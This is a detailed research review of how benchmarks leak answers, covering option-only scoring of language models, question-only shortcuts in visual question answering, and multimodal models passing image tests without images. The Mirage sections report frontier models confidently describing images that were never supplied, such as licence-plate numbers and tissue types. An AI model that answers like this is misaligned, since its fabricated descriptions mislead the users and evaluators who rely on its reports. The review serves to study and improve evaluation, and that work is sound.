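A large language model might choose the right option without seeing the question because it has memorized the test, the wording of the options reveals the answer, or it infers the question from the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried to separate these explanations. They tested four models on HellaSwag, ARC (science questions) and MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), giving them only the answer options. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag.

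To test for memorization, Balepur and colleagues restored the question and either wrote the correct answer in all four options, left the options blank, or omitted them. They still asked for the letter of the right option, which a model could identify only if it had memorized the item. The models beat the baseline only once, and by a small margin. This test would miss a model that had trained on the same questions with the options in a different order.

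They also asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. To compare the results with ordinary multiple-choice scores, they calculated how often a model would be right if it chose at random among the options it had called true. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options must have helped them. For example, a model might favour the one even number among odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with the options shown separately, which fits the evidence that single endings contain strong cues.

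The researchers also asked each model to write the missing question and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly from the options, and it usually worked better than giving the model an unrelated question. The researchers examined 43 ARC items in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and chosen the right option. In 42% of them, its question tested the same knowledge as the original. For instance, one original question described logging companies that don't replant trees and asked how this might affect people who need boards. LLaMA-2 asked what would happen if demand for lumber was high and the supply of trees was low. In a separate sample of 100 items, including some that LLaMA-2 answered wrong, 28 of its questions tested the same knowledge as the original.

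Balepur and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes infer the question, but that this doesn't explain all of their success. The explanation probably differs between tests. After training on the options alone, T5, an older model with less general knowledge, scored close to the baseline on ARC but 72.1% on HellaSwag. The larger models therefore probably relied on general knowledge to answer ARC questions without seeing them, whereas HellaSwag's endings contain patterns that even T5 could learn.

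It's debatable whether inferring the question from the options should count as a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flawed questions, gives an example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it's the only drink, which is irrelevant to the question. Or it might notice that the other three items don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. *BenchMarker* treats the second strategy as less of a problem, because the model has in effect answered the original question. To tell the two apart, the toolkit has language models reason step by step from the options and then guess the question. Another model checks whether the guess matches the real question. This method depends on the written reasoning reflecting how the model chose, which is not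 guaranteed.

Chandak and colleagues object to both strategies because any help from the options, however clever the inference, distorts a test of whether a model can produce an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone for several widely used tests. The last column below shows how far its score moved from the score expected from guessing towards 100%, so that tests with different numbers of options can be compared more fairly.

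| Benchmark | Expected from guessing | Options only, after training | Part of the distance from guessing to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |

Some of these tests were meant to improve on earlier ones. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and its developers reduced its four options to two after other researchers showed that models could do well by choosing the odd one out. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU's four options to ten, using wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. This made lucky guesses less likely but made the right answer easier to recognise without the question. Chandak and colleagues suspect that using language models to write options generally makes the problem worse.

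Scores from the options alone don't show that a model relies on cues in the options when it can also see the question. Training raised Qwen3-4B's options-only score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%.

### Grading free answers instead

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options. The model under test is given only the question and writes an answer. A second language model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the official one. Language models are also commonly used to judge answers without being given the official one, but the judge then has to work out the right answer itself.

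They first compared grading methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check exactly. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Grading method | Agreement with exact checking |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
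| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the official answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with exact checking, the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer on its own.

Most subjects have no program that can check answers, so the researchers graded 800 answers by hand for each of two other tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent language models grading the same answers agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Without the options, models' scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. Several open models also dropped in the rankings, including Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while several of OpenAI's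 GPT models rose.

The drop in scores can't be attributed entirely to shortcuts, because options also help models in legitimate ways. If a model works out an answer that isn't listed, the mismatch shows that the answer is wrong and the model can try again, which Chandak and colleagues often saw. These retries also made multiple-choice responses longer, so answer matching cost no more overall, even with its extra grading step.

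Answer matching doesn't suit the many multiple-choice questions that make sense only with their options, which show how specific the answer should be or rule out other correct answers. Removing such questions eliminated more than half of the items and left a larger share from science and mathematics. The method also doesn't suit tasks such as translation, where good answers can differ widely. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They therefore suggest continuing to report multiple-choice scores too, because a model that did well only under answer matching would be suspicious.

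## Visual questions answered from language habits, 2015 to 2018

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and gives a short answer. On the first large dataset for this task, a network given only the questions scored 50%, even though the task appears to require looking at the photograph. A network given both scored 58%.

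### How the questions gave answers away

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes for *VQA* (2015). Crowd workers looked at a photograph and wrote a question that a person could answer but a "smart robot" probably could not. They were told to ask only questions that required the image. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model gets full marks for an answer that at least three of the ten gave and partial marks for one that only one or two gave.

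Agrawal and colleagues tested both networks and people with and without the photographs.

| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.7% | 70.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Most common answer for the type of question | 37.5% | 71.0% | 35.8% | 9.4% |
| Network, question only | 50.4% | 78.4% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Network, question and photograph | 57.8% | 80.5% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
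| People, question only | 40.8% | 67.6% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| People, question and photograph | 83.3% | 95.8% | 83.4% | 72.7% |

Giving the network the photograph raised its score by 7 points overall, but by only 2 points on yes/no and number questions. The question-only network beat people who answered without the photograph, probably because it had learned in training which answers were common in this dataset. Always answering "yes" scored 71% on yes/no questions, although only 59% of the answers to them were "yes". This is partly because the scoring rule could give both "yes" and "no" full marks when people disagreed.

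Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, list some of the most lopsided answers. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. For "Is there a clock", the answer was "yes" 98% of the time. They credit Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, with identifying one reason for this. Workers wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, and people rarely ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless they can see one.

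Other regularities reflect facts about the world, such as the colour of bananas. A question-only score, like a hypothesis-only score, doesn't separate knowledge of these facts from the habits of the question writers.

### Simple models and unfinished questions

Many systems of the time had components meant to support reasoning, such as attention, which gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten, 2016) compared these systems with a simple network that predicted whether a photograph, a question and a proposed answer belonged together. The network averaged the words of each text, so it ignored their order. It scored 65.2% on the multiple-choice version of VQA, while published systems scored between 62% and 70%.

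On Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question, the simple network scored 67.1%, about five points above the best published system. When Jabri and colleagues trained it on the options alone, it still scored 52.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. People had written the wrong options for each question, so, as in many multiple-choice text tests, the right answer could often be picked out from the options alone. On questions about colours and shapes, the network scored about 57% with the photograph and 52% without it.

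In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested how much of the question three models used. They gave the models the beginning of each question and gradually added words. With half the words, the models gave the same answer as with the full question in 40% to 49% of cases and reached 67% to 74% of their full-question accuracy.

They also examined 263 questions, each of which workers had asked about at least 25 photographs. For 56% of these questions, a model without attention gave the same answer for at least half the photographs. For two models with attention, the figures were 42% and 40%. The right answer was often the same too, so these figures don't prove that the models ignored the photographs. Workers asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, so a model that answered "snow" every time would be right.

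### Pairs of similar photographs

Zhang and colleagues had already tried a remedy for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, asking workers to change each scene slightly so that the right answer flipped. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second photograph instead. For each question, a worker saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original, according to a neural network, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, contains about 1.1 million question-photograph pairs.

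Suppose the question is "What color is the fire hydrant?", and the hydrant is red in the original photograph and yellow in the new one. A question-only model receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and can get at most one of the two right, however well it has learned the usual colours of hydrants.

Goyal and colleagues tested a question-only network and three models that also used the photographs. One of those three, MCB, had won the 2016 competition on the original dataset.

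| Model | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Question and photograph, no attention | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt (with attention) | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB (with attention) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

Models trained on the original data lost 6 to 7 points on v2. The v2 test also included the original photographs, so the models must have done much worse on the new ones. The sizes of the two test sets imply that MCB scored about 46% on the new photographs alone. The drop from the original test to v2 was largest on yes/no questions, where MCB fell from 81% to 70%.

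Training on v2 helped, although part of the improvement came from having twice as much data. After training on v2, HieCoAtt got both photographs right for 17.7% of pairs, up from 13.5%, and gave the same answer to both for 49.4%, down from 59.9%.

The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. Often the object was too small to appear in similar photographs, or the answer rarely varied, as with the colour of bananas. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original. Some answers also remained more common than others across the dataset, which is why the question-only network still scored 43%.

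### Different usual answers in training and testing

In VQA v2, the usual answers were still much the same in the training and test sets, so a model could still benefit from learning them. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by dividing the existing data differently. They grouped questions by their first few words and their answer. For example, "What color is the" questions answered "white" formed one group, and those answered "black" formed another. Each group went entirely into either the training set or the test set. They also ensured that nearly all the important words in the test questions appeared in the training questions.

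VQA-CP v1 and v2 are made from the two VQA datasets. "CP" stands for "changing priors", where a prior is the usual answer to a type of question. In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. A few of the training answers still occur in the test set for the same type of question, because the ten people who answered each question sometimes disagreed.

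| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA v2 | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the type | 32.1% | 8.8% | 64.4% | 19.4% |
| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% | 68.0% | 35.1% |
| Question and photograph, no attention | 51.6% | 19.7% | 73.1% | 34.3% |
| SAN (with attention) | 52.0% | 25.0% | 68.9% | 38.4% |
| NMN (built from reusable modules) | 51.6% | 27.5% | 73.4% | 38.9% |
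| MCB (with attention) | 59.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% | 41.0% |

Every model lost at least 23 points and scored below chance on yes/no questions. The below-chance scores are good evidence that the models were relying on the answers that were most common in training, although these answers seldom reverse in ordinary use.

Agrawal and colleagues then built a model, GVQA, that used the question to decide what kind of answer to give, such as a colour, and recognised the contents of the photograph separately. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for SAN, the model they had based it on. On VQA v2 it scored about four points lower than SAN. Most of the gain on VQA-CP v2 came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number.

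### High scores from reversed guesses

Over the next two years, researchers published many methods that raised scores on VQA-CP. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued that most of these methods exploited how the test was built. Answers common in training were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method could score well just by avoiding the usual answer.

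To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that ignored the photograph and used only the first few words of the question. It guessed at random, but chose an answer more often the rarer it had been in training. Suppose that 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "no" and 10% are "yes", and that the test reverses these proportions. Guessing in the training proportions would be right 18% of the time:

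0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Guessing "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time would be right 82% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

On VQA-CP v2, the program scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, compared with 73% and 31% for the best published results that Teney and colleagues list. It got almost none of the other questions right, because they have too many possible answers. Even so, its overall score of 31.8% was slightly higher than GVQA's.

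Two common practices had helped to hide the problem. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose a model's settings using test scores. This favours settings that reverse the usual answers, even if nobody intends it. Researchers also checked that their methods still worked under normal conditions by retraining them on VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced and avoiding the usual one does less damage.

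Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training questions and tested the same trained model on those and on the official test set. One of their methods paired questions with random photographs and penalised a network for giving the right answers. It raised the network's test score from 39% to 55% but lowered its score on the held-out questions from 65% to 54%. When they retrained the network on VQA v2 in the usual way, the method appeared to lower its score by less than 3 points. They still consider VQA-CP useful but recommend concentrating on questions whose answers are neither a number nor yes or no, since these are hard to guess.

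*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network to rely on the parts of a photograph that people consider relevant. They raised one network's score on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1% respectively. The scores were almost the same, 48.1% and 49.1%, when the researchers chose the parts at random, so the gain evidently did not come from the choice of parts. A much cruder method reached 48.9%. As well as its usual training, it trained the network to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the data. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that all these methods work by making the network fit its training data less closely, which weakens its reliance on the usual answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%.

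### Cues that combine words and objects

A network that no longer relies on the type of question may still use other cues. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2's training data for combinations of words and objects that predicted an answer. When a question contained "what" and "sport" and the photograph contained a racket, the answer was "tennis" in 98% of 667 cases. The rule gives the wrong answer if the question is about a soccer field in the background. About 90% of the 1.12 million rules they found combined words with objects, so a question-only test could not have detected them.

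Dancette and colleagues then collected the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gave a wrong answer. A standard network called UpDown scored 63.5% on the whole validation set and 33.9% on these questions. Six methods that had raised its score on VQA-CP v2 by between 4 and 19 points changed its score on these questions by between −1.7 and +0.5 points. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the methods because they were trained on VQA v2, where the usual answers are less dominant and there is less to correct. Questions with unexpected answers may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the results give little sign that progress on VQA-CP carried over to cues of this kind.

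Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built nine test sets, each for a different cue, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the photograph or a combination of these. One method that had done well on VQA-CP improved results on only a few of them. To avoid artificially reversing answer frequencies between training and testing, Si and colleagues left the training data in its natural proportions and tested models on answers that were rare for a given cue. They took this approach from Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?*, whose title refers to testing a model on a blue rose after it has seen mostly red ones.

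A model that scores high on a test that reverses one known cue may have stopped using the cue, or it may be using it backwards, as BERT did with word overlap after training on HANS-style examples. Testing the same model on data where the cue still works can show which.

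## Image benchmarks that multimodal models pass without the image

The question-only networks of 2015 had to learn the usual answers from a dataset's training questions. Multimodal models accept images as well as text, and most now consist of a large language model with an image-processing network attached. Because the language model has already learned a great deal, these models can answer many questions about a picture without the picture and without training on the dataset. In 2024, two groups rebuilt existing image benchmarks by removing questions that text-only models could answer. By 2026, newer models were again answering almost half the questions in one rebuilt benchmark without its images.

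### Removing questions that need no image

In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models on six image benchmarks without giving them the images. One benchmark, MMMU, has college-level questions from 30 subjects. The language model GeminiPro answered 42.9% of them correctly, compared with about 22% for guessing. GeminiPro-Vision, which saw the images, scored 44.4%. Some questions in the six benchmarks, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contained their own answers. Others, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", needed only general knowledge.

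To build the MMStar benchmark, Chen and colleagues had eight text-only models answer 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks. They kept the 11,607 questions that no more than two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these, checking that each required its image.

The filter also removed some sound questions, because if eight models each guess among four options, three or more will be right about 32% of the time. Since the filter used these eight models' answers, they were bound to do poorly on the questions that remained. The other 14 text-only models are a fairer check, and none of them scored above 26.4% on MMStar, where guessing would score 24.6%.

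Chen and colleagues also proposed two measures for comparing multimodal models:

- Multimodal gain is a model's score with images minus its blind score.
- Multimodal leakage is its blind score minus the score of the language model it was built from, or zero if that is negative. It is meant to detect test questions that the model saw during multimodal training.

Refusals can inflate both gain and leakage. GPT-4V had the largest gain on MMStar, 43.6 points, but its blind score was only 13.5%, probably because it often declined to answer without an image. About 11 points of the gain come from that blind score being below chance. Leakage rises when the underlying language model refuses. Averaged over the six older benchmarks, Sphinx-X-MoE's blind score was about 14 points higher than its language model's score. The difference shrank to 5 points when Chen and colleagues showed the language model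 two solved examples, which made it refuse less often.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a stricter version of MMMU. The researchers had four text-only models answer every question ten times, and removed any question that at least three of the models got right more than five times. One of the models, Llama-3-70B, worked out which group most supported the Grange, a figure in a cartoon, from the fact that the Grange was a farmers' organisation. For a question about the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium, it picked the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

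Repeating each question makes lucky guesses less of a problem than they were for MMStar. But the rule is more lenient, because a question stays in the benchmark even if two of the models can reliably answer it.

Yue and colleagues drew 1,800 questions from the rest. Experts, with help from language models, increased the number of answer options from the usual four to ten and dropped 70 questions, many of which had little connection to their images. The researchers also made a screenshot or photo of each remaining question, so that a model had to read the question from the picture.

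| Test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% |
| MMMU-Pro questions with the original options | 64.7% |
| MMMU-Pro with up to ten options | 54.0% |
| MMMU-Pro as screenshots or photos | 49.7% |

Yue and colleagues take the overall drop as a sign that MMMU-Pro reduces guessing and shortcuts, but selecting different questions lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points. Adding options lowered it by 10.7 points, partly because it halved the score expected from guessing. If guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%, GPT-4o's score fell only from 53% to 47% at that step. The last drop may have occurred simply because text in photos is harder to read.

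### Training on the test set

Filters of this kind find questions that existing models can already answer. They can miss patterns that a model would learn if it practised on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for such patterns with a partial-input test that they call the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. They divide a benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
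2. They train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of the parts.
3. They score the model on the fifth part.
4. They repeat the process, starting with a fresh model each time, until they have scored all five parts.
5. They subtract the score that Qwen2-7B gets without this training.

On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the right option. On questions with numerical answers, the model gets partial credit for answers close to the correct value.

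| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other four fifths | Gain | GPT-4o's blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | not given |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

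The largest gains were on VSI-Bench, which has questions about the layout of rooms in videos, and CV-Bench, which has questions about the number and position of objects in images. The questions in both were generated from templates, which left strong patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

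A blind test without training would not have shown this difference between benchmarks. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored near chance on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training raised its score much more on VSI-Bench. The exact gains are less certain. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points when the researchers repeated the test, and it was also about 18 points when they counted Qwen2-7B's unusable answers as wrong.

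GPT-4o answered over half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without images, yet Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on the questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from its original training on general text. They also found that scores without images rose with the size of a multimodal model's language component on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. The rise on MMMU fits their explanation, since larger language models usually store more knowledge.

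However, the MMMU result doesn't rule out learnable patterns. The test covers only 847 questions across many subjects, so Qwen2-7B had fewer than 700 examples to learn from in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. The model's gain also depends on the scoring method, and was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted how often its top answer was right.

Knowledge and learnable patterns need different remedies. When "2" is the usual answer to counting questions, a designer can include more scenes with other numbers. Rebalancing the answers won't help if a model already knows what the Grange was, so the designer has to ask something that only the cartoon reveals. The two can also overlap. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres in their longest dimension and hardly vary, so a model could estimate a dishwasher's size from general knowledge or from the benchmark's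 other questions.

Models can also learn the patterns from ordinary training data made in the same way as the benchmark. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them with the videos included. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1, while its score without the videos rose by 18.8 points, from 25.9 to 44.7. A developer who saw only the first increase could easily mistake most of it for better spatial understanding.

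### What pruning VSI-Bench achieved

To reduce these patterns, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question, such as one that removed questions about objects close to the average size for their category. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54%. For the trained LLaVA-Video model, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average.

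The comparison with random removal shows that the choice of questions mattered, but the benefit was large only for the two models with the highest blind scores. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the gap narrowed slightly, from 9.0 to 8.5 points. The filters also changed what the benchmark tests, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues released the filtered version as a separate benchmark. They did not repeat the stress test on it.

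Brown and colleagues also tried an automated method, Iterative Bias Pruning, adapted from AFLite, the filtering method behind WinoGrande. It removes the most predictable questions in batches and retests the rest after each batch, since each removal can make other questions more or less predictable. For speed, they scored VSI-Bench's questions with a simpler classifier that used hand-chosen features of the text. At the same 54% removal rate, the gap widened to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than with the handwritten filters. On MMMU, removing the 100 questions on which training had helped Qwen2-7B most had no more effect than removing questions at random.

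### Answers about images that were never there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages. For example, Gemini-3-Pro supplied the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Instructing the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluators often do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

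The researchers then tested four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames. They left the prompts unchanged, so a model might still read that it was an expert analysing radiology images. They define a mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The four models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

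These figures are hard to interpret because the mirage score ignores chance. Suppose a model scores 70% with the images and 50% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 50/70, or 71%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model gained 45 points over guessing with the images and 25 points without them. The corrected ratio is 25/45, or 56%:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

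The distortion is greatest on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes/no questions. A model that scored 80% with the X-rays and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 63% but a corrected ratio of zero.

The next table applies the correction to three models and benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give detailed figures. It assumes a chance level of 25% on MMMU-Pro, which they describe as having four options per question, and 20% on the other two benchmarks, which have five.

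| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
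| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

On average, the correction lowers the ratio from 63% to 47%. The models could still get much of their advantage over guessing without the images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose builders had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. But the figures conflict with one of the study's main claims, that blind accuracy was always larger than the number of points the images added. Gemini-3-Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without the images, and the images added 37 points. Its figures for MedXpertQA-MM also contradict the claim. The figures and the claim may come from different runs.

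Gemini-3-Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Its low scores without images might mean that it depended more on them, or that it declined to answer more often when they were missing. As with hypothesis-only scores, a high score without the image doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

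Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a medical benchmark's questions from their wording alone. They used ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of its training questions without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

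Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study "damning" and cited this result as a sign that something was "deeply wrong". The result is strong evidence against the benchmark, because a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray. It is much weaker evidence about the multimodal models that scored lower, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same collection. Like the VSI-Bench result, it shows that the questions contain patterns a model can learn.

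### Guessing with and without being told

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of testing GPT-5.1 without images. In "mirage mode", they asked the usual question and didn't mention that the image was missing. In "guess mode", they told the model that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2.

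GPT-5.1 may draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as if it had an image, and reason more cautiously from the question alone when it treats its answer as a guess. In a related test, Gemini-3-Pro's scores without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark during training.

The comparison of the two modes doesn't establish this explanation. It involved one model and one wording, and the extra instruction also called for an answer based on the model's knowledge, which might have changed how the model approached the question. The comparison gives stronger evidence that a blind score depends on the prompt. A researcher who screens questions by telling a model to guess may therefore keep some that the model can answer without the image under ordinary conditions.

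### B-Clean and the effect of lucky guesses

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which prepares a separate version of a benchmark for each group of models being compared. They test every model in mirage mode, without the images, and remove every question that any model answered correctly. They then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. They also describe an optional step, training a text-only model to find and remove more questions, but did not use it in their experiment.

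| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been sound. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

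1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

If no model could do better than guess without the images, B-Clean would still remove about 58% of a benchmark's questions. With ten models, it would remove 94%. MMMU-Pro had reduced the effect of lucky guesses by asking each question ten times, which B-Clean does not do.

The lower scores are also hard to interpret, because the method keeps only questions that the models got wrong without the images. Some of those are probably harder than average, or have wording that points to a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. It may have repeated some of the wrong answers it gave without the images, which would suggest that it relied on the text even when it had them. Unusually difficult images or errors in the answer key could also have contributed.

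Asadi and colleagues advise using B-Clean scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, but the changes were very small. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models swapped places after starting less than half a point apart.

### Follow-up work on mirages

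In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, to look for signs of mirages in answers given with the image present. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if the model instead responded that it couldn't see an image. To reduce differences in wording, they compared paraphrases of the same question that led to different labels.

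The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict the label. Linear probes trained on these paraphrases, using the models' main internal representations, were right 57% to 75% of the time on a separate set of answers split evenly between the labels, where guessing would score 50%. Probes that used the difference between the activity with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. This higher accuracy is partly to be expected, because the labels came largely from comparing the model's answers with and without the image. The labels also capture whether a model admits that an image is missing, which is different from whether it uses an image that is there.

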